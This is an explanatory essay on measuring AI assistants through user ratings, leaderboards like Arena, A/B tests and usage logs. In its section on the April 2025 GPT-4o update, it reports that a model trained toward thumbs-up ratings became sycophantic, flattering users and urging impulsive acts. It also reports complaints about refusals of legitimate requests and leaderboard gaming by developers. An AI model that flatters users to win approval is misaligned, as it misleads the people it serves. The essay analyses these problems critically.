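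The questionnaire also changed partway through. At first it listed five assistants, and people had to type in any others. After about 80 responses, Awan and colleagues noticed that people often typed DeepSeek and Mistral, so they added both to the list. To check whether the change affected answers, they compared satisfaction with ChatGPT among early and late participants and found no significant difference. But these two groups, of 119 and 118 people, together make up the second wave, which began after the change, so both groups saw the same list. This problem matters less for the satisfaction averages, because they come only from the second wave.

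When asked for the most frustrating limitation, 22% of the 170 people who answered named hallucination (invented facts or citations), and 15% named content filtering, such as refusals of legitimate requests. In Anthropic's interviews with Claude users, unreliability was also a more common complaint than excessive restrictions. Only 3% of the survey's participants mentioned sycophancy. That figure may understate the problem, because people who enjoy being agreed with have little reason to complain.

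Awan and colleagues say the top two complaints trade off directly, with stricter filters reducing hallucination but increasing refusals. Their survey doesn't test this, and the two can be separate problems. For example, a model could stop inventing legal cases without refusing more requests for crime fiction.

### What a survey of the public adds

Anthropic (2026) had the polling company YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. YouGov recruited respondents from its online panel, set quotas within each state for age, gender, education and race, and weighted the answers to match the population.

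This design includes people who don't use AI. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried that people would lose their jobs to it, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it at all. The figure for the whole public was 64%, so a survey of daily users alone would have underestimated public worry by 10 points. It would also have missed the views of many affected people, such as workers whose employer is considering AI they have never tried.

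The public's answers also show that people can rate AI highly without wanting it. Three-quarters of respondents thought AI was at least as good as people at research. Yet nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work, even for the tasks at which they considered AI most capable.

Anthropic gives a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, which accounts only for random sampling error. People who join an online panel may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, and weighting can't fully correct for that.

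The form of the questions also affects the results. Respondents could choose only three hopes from a list of 17, but they could express worry about as many of 20 harms as they liked, and "somewhat worried" counted as worry. Anthropic therefore warns against comparing the 48% who hoped for cures with the 64% who worried about jobs.

Someone who has never used Claude can't say how satisfying it is, so a survey of the public isn't automatically better for judging a product. But this sample was large enough to include 2,717 people who used AI daily both at work and at home, seven times the total number of responses to Awan and colleagues' survey. Asking those people to rate their assistants would give a much firmer comparison.

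### Why the same experience can get different ratings

Ratings also depend on what people expected, as Morabito and colleagues showed by changing the description of a model. In Awan and colleagues' survey, people rated ChatGPT 4.16 on average if it was their first AI assistant and 2.82 if they had started with another. Awan and colleagues suggest that the first assistant sets expectations for later ones, but people who started with another assistant may instead have had different needs from the beginning. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning newcomers to a first assistant. Expectations can also change during use, which is one cause of the response shift that medical researchers study.

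*Acquiescence* is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. The System Usability Scale limits its effect by mixing favourable and unfavourable statements. Someone who answers 5 to everything gets 4 points for each favourable statement and none for each unfavourable one, for a score of 50. Answering 4 to everything also gives 50. If all the statements were favourable, these answers would give scores of 100 and 75.

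Mixed wording also causes problems. Some people overlook that a statement is negative, and some researchers forget to reverse the scores. Brooke now has doubts about the original choice and says an all-positive version appears to be just as valid. Opposites can also be hard to write. Banks dropped reversed statements because, for example, feeling alone isn't the opposite of being together. That makes sense for companionship, but it leaves the scale less protected against people who agree with everything.

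People in different cultures may also use the same scale differently. In 1995 the psychologists Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson reported that Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint of rating scales more often than North American students did, while students in the United States were the most likely to choose the extremes. The differences were small, but many differences between AI products are also small. If one assistant has more users in Japan and another has more in the United States, the assistants' average ratings could differ even if both groups were equally satisfied. Evaluators can compare ratings within each country, or ask everyone to rate the same recorded conversation to see how their use of the scale differs.

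Translation adds further problems. Non-native speakers of English had trouble with the word "cumbersome" in the System Usability Scale, so some researchers now use "awkward", as in the version printed in *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025). More seriously, one of the English tables in Piao's article wrongly describes the chatbot as *not* providing relevant information, where the original Chatbot Usability Scale says that it gives only the information the user needs. Participants saw the correct wording in Chinese.

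A difference between translations is easy to mistake for a difference between cultures. Piao's analysis left out the statements on privacy and response time, each of which forms its own group in the original scale. It found three groups of related statements, where the original had five. Piao suggests that Chinese users may see usability in broader categories, but the analysis could not have found the two omitted groups however those users see usability.

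### What people remember of a session

People usually fill out questionnaires about an experience after it is over. In 1996, Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman tested how well people's memories of pain match what they felt at the time. They had 154 patients rate their pain every minute during a colonoscopy and later asked them how much pain they had felt in total. The patients' answers closely followed their pain at its worst moment and during the last three minutes. Patients who had longer procedures didn't remember noticeably more pain.

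Psychologists call this the peak-end rule. In its simplest form, it predicts the remembered rating as the average of the worst moment and the last one. Suppose the shop could record two customers' frustration every five minutes, from 0 to 10:

| Customer | Frustration during the chat | Sum | Peak-end prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up after 10 minutes | 4, 8 | 12 | (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 |
| Gets a refund after 40 minutes | 4, 8, 7, 7, 6, 5, 4, 2 | 43 | (8 + 2) / 2 = 5 |

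The second customer had the same experience as the first plus another half hour of frustration, but the rule predicts that she will remember the chat as less frustrating. A company could exploit this by having its agent end every slow conversation with a warm apology. Customers might be more satisfied even though they had wasted just as much time.

Redelmeier, Kahneman and the psychologist Joel Katz later tested the idea in a randomised trial with 682 colonoscopy patients. For half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three extra minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant, 4.4 out of 10 compared with 4.9, and were slightly more likely to return for another.

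Memory therefore matters in practice even when it is inaccurate. How the kettle buyer remembers the chat may help the shop predict whether she will come back better than a record of every minute would. But to reduce the frustration its agent causes, the shop needs to know how she felt at the time. The rule may also fit some uses of AI badly, because someone who has used an assistant every day for a year has no last moment to judge it by, whereas a colonoscopy has a clear end.

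To rely less on memory, researchers can ask people at random moments how they feel, a method called experience sampling. Psychologists began using it in the 1970s with electronic pagers. An AI developer could show a single question, such as "How frustrated are you right now?", at random times during use. The times should be random because people who choose when to answer may do so mainly when they are delighted or angry.

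Experience sampling interrupts people with a question, which they may ignore when they are busiest or most annoyed. If the developer samples random minutes, a 40-minute chat is four times as likely to receive a question as a 10-minute one. The results then describe the average minute of use, so to learn about the average conversation, the developer has to give answers from long chats less weight. Unlike a diary, experience sampling misses mistakes that people discover after they stop using the system.

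## Side-by-side comparison of models by their users

Asking people to pick the better of two answers to the same request avoids the problem that some people rate more generously than others. It also works for requests with no reference answer, such as writing a wedding speech.

A vote shows only which of two responses the user preferred, though, so someone who picks the better of two bad speeches casts the same vote as someone who picks the better of two good ones.

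### How votes become a ranking

Counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Most leaderboards therefore use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a single rating and assumes that the gap between two ratings determines how often one beats the other. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, the formula is:

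chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

If A leads by 50 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.125), or 0.75, and A should win 1/1.75 of the votes, about 57%. A lead of 100 points means 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. Software searches for the ratings under which the actual votes are most probable. The predicted vote shares depend only on the gaps between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change them.

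Small gaps between models take many votes to detect. A model with a 10-point Elo lead over another is expected to win 51.4% of the votes between them, and it takes about 4,600 such votes to distinguish that from an even split with 95% confidence.

The ratings also predict the results of matchups that never took place. If model A leads B by 50 points and B leads C by 50, A should beat C 64% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such predictions assume. Preferences must be consistent, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Every model must be linked to every other through a chain of shared opponents. The results used must be a fair sample of each model's performance.

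### Arena in late 2026

The best-known leaderboard of this kind began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company called LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie.

In June 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, or about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Some of those conversations didn't compare two models, but the ratings still come only from people who chose to vote. Arena now has separate rankings for web development, images, video, search, documents and agents.

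Arena makes money by selling AI developers and other companies detailed results from its users' votes. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that sales had reached an annual rate of $100 million eight months after the launch. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), and Arena said it had expanded from preference votes to measuring factual accuracy and agents' abilities.

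Arena now sells services to companies whose products it ranks. This gives it a reason to keep them happy, but also to protect its reputation, since nobody would pay for rankings they thought were rigged. A policy it published under its old name, LMArena, promises open ranking code and released data so that outsiders can check the results.

### What the critics found and how Arena replied

Singh and colleagues did such a check using records of 2 million contests involving 243 models, drawn partly from Arena's public data and partly from their own collection. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

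Their main complaint is that some developers tested many versions of a model in private and published only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to its April 2025 release of Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs. Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because the highest score is partly due to luck.

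To test this, they entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Arena answered that the gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise, because their confidence intervals overlap. That is true, but it doesn't refute the complaint, because a developer who can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one. The dispute is about how large the benefit is. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain in two places, once as about 100 points from ten versions and once as about 50 points from twenty, and these figures can't both hold under the same assumptions. Arena objects that they chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000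 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in.

Arena's figure is plausible for luck alone. With 3,000 votes, chance typically moves a rating by about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high. But a developer's versions differ, so the developer also learns from private testing which one voters like most, and fresh votes won't remove that advantage. Arena considers this a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The programmer Willison called it "a classic example of gaming a leaderboard".

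Whether users benefit from the version of a model that voters like most depends on whether it is also the most useful version and whether the public gets it. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second with a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the public one, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news report. Users were puzzled that the public version seemed worse than models ranked below Maverick.

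Arena and Singh and colleagues give similar totals for the share of voting data that goes to open models, whose weights anyone can download. Singh and colleagues report 8.9% for models they class as fully open source and 29.7% for other open-weight models, or 38.6% in total. Arena gives 40.9% and disputes a figure of 8.8%, which is close to Singh and colleagues' share for fully open source models alone. Singh and colleagues' stronger point is that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the data.

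Training on Arena data can raise a model's score on a closely related test. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It gained little on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result is not evidence about human votes. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard's rankings and Arena's, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for one trained on Arena data. The experiment therefore does not show how much such training would improve a model's results in human votes.

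Singh and colleagues also found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in the contests, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. Removing models can break the chains of shared opponents that the ratings depend on. The researchers asked Arena to publish every private score, limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time, and list the models it removes. Arena agreed to mark retired models. It did not agree to publish every score, but said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

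### Length and style

Even when no one manipulates the voting, users can vote for the worse answer. A long answer with headings and bold type looks thorough, and few voters check the facts. Voters may also favor answers that flatter them.

Surge AI reviewed 500 votes from the Arena leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, voters preferred an answer with an invented line from *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge sells human-labelled data to AI developers, so it benefits if they distrust free public votes. The 52% is also strangely high, because choosing at random between two answers would produce disagreement half the time, and Arena's votes aren't random, since they produce lasting gaps between models. Either the voters and Surge's reviewers had very different standards, or the 500 votes were between answers unusually close in quality.

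Arena's operators introduced a correction, called style control, in August 2024. They added the differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry calculation:

log-odds that A wins = A's strength − B's strength + c × (A's style − B's style)

The software estimates c and the models' strengths together from the votes. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, c is positive, and models that write long answers lose some of their rating. Length had by far the largest effect of the features tested, and some smaller, wordier models dropped in the ranking.

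The correction treats length as a bias, which it often isn't. A recipe that includes the oven temperature is longer and better than one that leaves it out. Vote records can't fully separate voters who liked the extra content from those who were impressed by the extra words. An experimenter could separate them by showing voters the same content at two lengths.

### HUMAINE: who votes, and on what

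Arena's voters choose to take part, and nobody knows how well they represent other users. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), who work at the research-participant website Prolific, recruited participants instead. Their method, HUMAINE, had 23,404 people in the UK and the US compare 28 models. The participants came from 22 groups defined by country together with age, ethnicity or political affiliation.

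Each participant picked a topic and typed messages that went to two unnamed models at once. They had to send at least three messages, and the median conversation had six turns. An algorithm chose model pairs whose outcome was hard to predict, because votes on those pairs are the most informative. A small AI model checked for lazy replies, and participants who received three warnings could not continue.

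Sending the same message to both models keeps the comparison fair but makes the conversation awkward. If one model asks how many guests are coming to a dinner and the other has already written the menu, no single reply suits both.

Participants then chose a winner or a tie overall and on four dimensions: task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the model adapted, and trust and safety. The four dimensions came from a pilot study in which 514 people rated models on 30 qualities. Many of those ratings were so closely correlated that the researchers couldn't treat them as separate constructs, and people who liked a model apparently liked nearly everything about it.

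Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models tested. Newer models have since replaced most of them, so the disagreements between groups are of more lasting interest than the ranking. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

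Some of this movement is noise. Each group made roughly 1,800 to 2,600 comparisons, or only about 130 to 190 per model, and many lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But the groups were similar in size, so chance should have moved the ranks about as much for ethnicity and politics as for age. The larger shift across ages is therefore probably real.

Rankings also varied by dimension. xAI's Grok 3 came second on task performance but eighth on communication style. A company that needs a model to check contracts could reasonably weigh these results differently from one that needs a model to chat with hotel guests.

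### When a tie means "I can't tell"

Participants declared a tie on the overall winner in 10% of comparisons and on trust and safety in 65%. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ties on trust and safety may be so common because the models have become about equally safe, or because an ordinary conversation gives people little to judge safety by.

The latter is easy to believe because most conversations were requests for information, on subjects from health to sport and cooking. Asking two models for a banana bread recipe doesn't show how either would respond to a user who discloses self-harm. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together needs a trustworthy answer, but if both models sound confident, only a person who already knows the answer can tell which to trust.

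Ties on task performance also rose with age, from 32% in the youngest group to 39% in the oldest, while ties on communication style stayed between 17% and 20%. Judging whether an answer is correct takes more knowledge than judging whether it is friendly.

A model's score depends on how the evaluator counts ties. Suppose 100 people compare two models on trust, and 20 choose A, 15 choose B and 65 declare a tie. If each tie counts as half a win, as in HUMAINE's scores, A gets 52.5% and the models look almost equal. If ties are left out, A gets 57%. Neither figure shows how many of the 65 found the models equally trustworthy and how many could not tell which was more trustworthy.

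HUMAINE's statistical model gives each dimension its own tendency to produce ties:

chance of a tie = ν / (e^d + e^(−d) + ν)

Here d is A's advantage over B, and ν is the tendency to tie on that dimension. For evenly matched models, d is 0, so a ν of 0.22 gives 10% ties and a ν of 3.7 gives 65%. The ν term keeps a dimension with many ties from distorting the estimated strengths, but it doesn't explain the ties. An evaluator could learn more about them by adding an "I can't tell" button. Petrova and colleagues recommend testing trust in conversations designed to bring it up, such as requests for advice when a lot is at stake.

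### One average for two kinds of voter

Suppose voters under 40 prefer model A to model B 70% of the time, and older voters prefer A 40% of the time. If the two groups cast equally many votes, A wins 55% overall, which is a 35-point lead on the Elo scale. But A leads by 147 points among younger voters and trails by 70 among older voters. The pooled result describes neither group, and a 65-year-old who relied on it would pick the model that older voters like less.

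The lead also depends on who votes. If older voters cast more than two-thirds of the votes, B would move ahead even though neither the models nor anyone's taste had changed. Petrova and colleagues weight their groups to match census figures, which sets the mix of voters but still yields one average. They also publish each group's results separately, which is more useful to someone choosing a model.

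Even the 70% is ambiguous. It could mean that seven in ten young voters always prefer A, or that every young voter prefers A for seven tasks in ten. In the first case people should use different models, and in the second each person should switch between models according to the task. HUMAINE can't distinguish these cases because it collected about one comparison per participant. An evaluator would have to ask the same people to vote on many tasks.

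### Choosing a set of models instead of a winner

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that a single ranking is the wrong output. One of their objections is that Bradley-Terry may not rank a model first even if a majority of voters prefers it to each of the others. Suppose three models meet equally often. A beats B with 51% of votes and beats C with 60%, while B beats C with 95%. A beats both other models, but B gets the highest rating because it beats C by such a large margin.

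Voters' preferences can also be circular, so that model 1 beats model 2, model 2 beats model 3, and model 3 beats model 1. If the margins are equal, Bradley-Terry gives all three models the same rating, just as it would if voters had no preferences.

Maximal lotteries, an idea from the theory of voting, avoid both problems. The calculation starts from the margin between each pair:

M(i, j) = (votes for i − votes for j) / all votes between i and j

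A lottery gives each model i a probability p(i). Its expected margin against an opponent j is the sum of p(i) × M(i, j) over all the models. The maximal lottery is the one whose worst expected margin is as high as possible. A model drawn from it wins at least half the time, on average, against any opponent. If one model beats all the others, it gets the whole probability. In an even circle, each of the three gets a third. Exact copies of a model merely share its probability, so a developer can't change the other models' results by entering duplicates. (This doesn't cure private testing, where the developer hides the duplicates and keeps the best score.)

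Khalaf and colleagues show, however, that a maximal lottery can neglect a large group. In their example, English-speaking voters prefer model 1 to both others and model 2 to model 3, while Spanish-speaking voters have the circular preferences just described. Within each group, every preference is held by 80% to 20%. If 51% of voters are English speakers, the lottery always picks model 1, although 80% of Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to it. If the share of English speakers falls to 49%, the lottery switches to picking models 1 and 3 with almost equal probability.

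Their remedy, the robust lottery, maximises the worst result in any group. In this example, it gives model 1 a probability of two-thirds and model 2 one-third. Model 2 is included because it beats model 3, which Spanish speakers prefer to model 1. The lottery wins at least 40% of the time in both groups against any opponent, whereas model 1 alone wins only 20% of the time against model 3 among Spanish speakers.

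Khalaf and colleagues also divided Arena votes by the language of the request. The ordinary maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4, and did considerably better in its weakest language group.

A lottery suits a company that can send requests to several models, or a reader who wants a shortlist. Someone choosing one assistant would learn more from the votes of people like them. The robust version of the lottery also protects only the groups that an evaluator defines. If the evaluator divides votes only by language, for example, it does not protect older users whose preferences differ from those of younger people who speak the same language.

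### Tests that users run for themselves

Many people try a new model on their own work instead of consulting leaderboards, which they call vibe-testing. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers from social media about this practice. Of these, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had used a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When judging answers, 92% considered correctness, 59% clarity and 41% how well the answer fitted their way of working.

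Nearly all the respondents had technical backgrounds, and 92% used AI every day. They had also chosen to answer a survey about testing AI, so the 82% is surely too high for users in general. The 86% includes anyone who had noticed such a mismatch even once.

Itzhak and colleagues also examined 40 public comparisons from blogs, forums, news sites and YouTube. They concluded that users personalise both what they ask and what they look for in the answers. Users decide the type of task, the background they give, and how much they leave vague. They may look for a suitable tone, an answer that is easy to follow, or code they can paste straight into a project. Two people can therefore run the same prompt, agree that both answers are correct, and still prefer different models.

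They automated this to study it at scale. A language model turns a short description, such as "a student with limited Python experience", into a profile of what the person asks for and values. It then rewrites standard programming problems as that person might phrase them. Other models compare the answers from the person's point of view, ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one and otherwise judging by the priorities in the profile.

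The rewriting often changed the winner. These are GPT-5.1's win rates on one set of problems for two of the four invented users:

| Opponent and user | Original problem | Neutral rewording | Personalised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, beginner | 9% | 8% | 94% |
| GPT-4o, advanced developer | 88% | 95% | 82% |

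GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model, explained its code like a tutor. The original problems didn't indicate that the user was a beginner. With that information in the prompt, GPT-5.1 explained more and usually won. The original problems had therefore tested each model's default style as much as its ability to help a beginner.

The size of these swings is less certain. The same profile shaped both the question and the judging, which favours a model that follows the profile's instructions closely. GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B were also two of the three judges when they were compared with each other. Six graduate students checked a small sample and agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time on the original problems. Agreement was lower on the personalised problems, where the winner changed, but that sample was too small to be conclusive.

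Someone who wants to vibe-test carefully can borrow methods from the larger experiments. They can collect requests from their own recent work, write down what a good answer needs before reading the responses, and have a friend hide the models' names so that expectations don't sway their judgment. They should also collect more than a handful of requests, because if two models are equally good, one of them will win at least seven of ten comparisons about a third of the time.

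## Ratings, A/B tests and usage records from deployed systems

Someone who tests two models on their own work may compare a few dozen answers. The company that runs a chatbot has records of millions of conversations, many with people who would never join a study. The users had real tasks but weren't answering an evaluator's question, so the evaluator has to work out what a click or a return visit means.

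### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Most chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. A click, usually made just after reading the answer, records whether the user approved of it, but few people click. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that users of a chat tool for software developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only about 200 turns, or 0.6%.

Few users click thumbs up or thumbs down, so the results depend heavily on which users do. Suppose users are satisfied with 8,000 of 10,000 answers. If they rate 0.4% of the good answers thumbs up and 1.4% of the bad ones thumbs down, the company gets 32 thumbs up and 28 thumbs down. Only 53% of the clicks are positive, although 80% of the answers satisfied people. If the share of positive clicks rises next month, the answers may have improved, or annoyed users may have stopped clicking.

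Thumbs ratings can also miss the worst failures. In tests for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily used the thumbs to report an unhelpful or irrelevant answer. When the problem seemed more serious, such as a potentially harmful answer, some looked for another way to report it, especially if they thought the thumbs only counted votes. A five-star scale was no better, because participants were unsure what to rate.

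*UXBench* uses behaviour to detect dissatisfaction among users who don't rate answers. It derives two signs from what people did around answers they had explicitly disliked. One is a follow-up sent too quickly for the user to have read the answer. The other is a complaint, a dismissal or a repeat of the same request. Neither sign detects a user who believes a wrong answer and leaves.

### Session length, reading and return visits

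Companies also record how long people stay, how much they read and whether they come back. *SkillChain* (2026), which describes a shopping assistant, defines dwell time as the average number of seconds people spend on the response page per session. Its full-read rate is the share of sessions in which the user scrolls to the end of the response, and its return rate is the share of users who come back within a set period. Dwell time and full-read rate are more useful together, because someone who reaches the end in two seconds has scrolled through the response without reading it.

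Most of these records have at least two plausible explanations:

| Record | Favourable explanation | Unfavourable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Long session | The user is doing a large job | The user can't get a usable answer |
| Short session | The first answer was enough | The user gave up |
| Repeated request | The user wants another version | The first answer failed |
| Return the next day | The assistant was useful | Yesterday's answer was wrong |

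Microsoft Design's *The missing seat at the frontier team table* describes a team that mistook long sessions for a sign of success. The team optimised its conversational AI product for session length, and the numbers looked strong. But interviews and observation showed that people in long sessions were often confused. They rephrased their questions, went over the same issues again and didn't know how to get out. The team then redefined success as completing the task, and repeat queries fell by nearly a third within two sprints (short development cycles).

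Microsoft Design doesn't name the product and tells the story to argue for giving user researchers a larger role. Fewer repeat queries could also mean people gave up sooner.

Combining several signals helps, but not if they are combined by fixed rules. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) found no single behaviour that correlated strongly with users' ratings in 5,000 conversations with an assistant for recipes and home repairs. Three outsiders also rated transcripts from the user's point of view. Their ratings correlated well with one another's (0.70) but poorly with the users' own (0.24), so agreement among reviewers is weak evidence that they have understood the user.

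*From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) studied the AI summaries that search engines show above their results. Scores based on the quality of the summary correlated only weakly with the satisfaction people reported. A method that also considered each user's behaviour did better than these scores and better than methods that gave each behaviour a fixed meaning.

### A/B tests

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users a new version of a product and leaves the others with the old one. Because the assignment is random, the company can attribute a large enough difference between the groups to the new version. If the new version's sessions were longer on average, for example, the company could conclude that the change lengthened them, but it still wouldn't know whether users stayed because they were absorbed or because they were confused.

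*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes such tests for chat models built to be engaging. It measures engagement breadth, the average share of periods in which a user is active, and engagement depth, the average amount of use among people who use the product at all. For both, the result is a percentage lift:

lift = (average with new version − average with old version) / average with old version

Depth, the average time per person who chats, can mislead even in a properly randomised test. Suppose each version goes to 100 people for one day. With the old version, 50 people chat for 10 minutes each. With the new version, 50 people still chat for 10 minutes each, and ten more chat for 4 minutes each. Breadth, the number of people who chat, rises by 20%, but depth falls from 10 minutes to 9, although the new version makes nobody chat less. The two depth averages cover different kinds of people, so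 comparing them loses the benefit of random assignment. Averaging over everyone in each group avoids this problem and shows a rise from 5 minutes to 5.4.

A/B tests are also slow and scarce. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) reports that each one takes up user traffic, runs for several days and competes with other tests for a slot. The paper therefore trains a model to predict engagement in advance, then checks the predictions against later A/B tests without adjusting the method. This could help a company decide which changes to test first, though even accurate predictions of engagement miss whatever engagement itself fails to measure.

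### How Clio summarises conversations

Logs of clicks and time spent don't show what people were talking about, and reading their conversations would invade their privacy. Anthropic built Clio to study Claude conversations in bulk. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on Clio's privacy, describes how it works. A language model first extracts a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. Software then groups similar descriptions into clusters and drops clusters with too few conversations (for example, fewer than 50) or too few users. Each remaining cluster gets a summary, which a model grades for privacy from 1 (it contains names or other direct identifiers) to 5 (it contains only general details).

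If the kettle shop used such a tool, it might learn that 900 customers had been offered the same voucher again after declining it, even if nobody had thought to look for this. It wouldn't learn whether any of them had a kettle by Saturday, because the tool analyzes only the conversations.

*Clio* (2024), Anthropic's original paper, acknowledges that personal details could still get through if several safeguards fail together. A summary that identifies nobody could also reveal something sensitive about a community.

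### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies can also use people's ratings to train the next model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), for example, uses the heart emoji that people add to a chatbot's answers, partly because hearts correlate with whether people keep using the chatbot. Ratings are then both a measure of the model and a target it is trained toward.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened when the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. To train ChatGPT's models, OpenAI has them write answers, scores the answers with several reward signals, and makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. In spring 2025 OpenAI combined the new signal with other changes in one update of GPT-4o. Each change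 had looked beneficial on its own.

An invented example shows how adding a reward based on thumbs ratings can change which answer scores higher. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main reward and 5 on the thumbs reward, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and the thumbs reward has the rest, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 7.4 to 6.6. If the main reward's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8.

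In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably added to the shift. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, we can't tell from its account how much the ratings contributed.

The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. The offline evaluations, which run without users, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in the A/B test seemed to like it. The A/B result was weaker evidence than it appeared, because the test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also used in training. A model trained to earn thumbs up should do well on that measure whether or not it has become more useful.

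Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy either. It chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that evening OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

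OpenAI then promised to treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

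The episode doesn't show that testers' hunches are generally better than statistics. It became famous because the hunch was right, and OpenAI gives no count of launches that went well despite a tester's unease. But a hunch takes little work to follow up. OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples and checked how often the new model agreed with users who were wrong.

### The protests when GPT-4o was withdrawn

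In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained that GPT-5 was "cold" and "robotic", according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), and OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. In early 2026 OpenAI announced that it would also end outside software's access to GPT-4o in February.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest over the loss of GPT-4o. In 402 of them (27%), people expressed attachment, for example by describing the model as a companion. Others had built their work around it, and one called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Many objected to having no say, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected comments in Japanese and English, including one from a user in Japan who had cried all morning.

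*Empathy Is Not What Changed* treats the protest as grief rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. That may fit some posts, but not the people who had lost a working tool. The 27% is a share of protest posts, so it can't show how many ChatGPT users were attached to the model.

An ordinary A/B test would have had trouble detecting this attachment, because it measures how people use a product they still have, and these users were reacting to the loss of GPT-4o. OpenAI had written in May that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its launch process. The company could have asked a sample of regular users how they would feel if GPT-4o disappeared, or withdrawn it for a week from a small random group of consenting users.

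### When people engage with what they say they don't want

Attachment isn't necessarily bad, since people are also attached to things that are good for them. But the protests raise the question of whether people's use of a product is evidence that it serves them. Researchers distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Social media companies have long relied on revealed preferences to rank posts, ordering them by predicted engagement.

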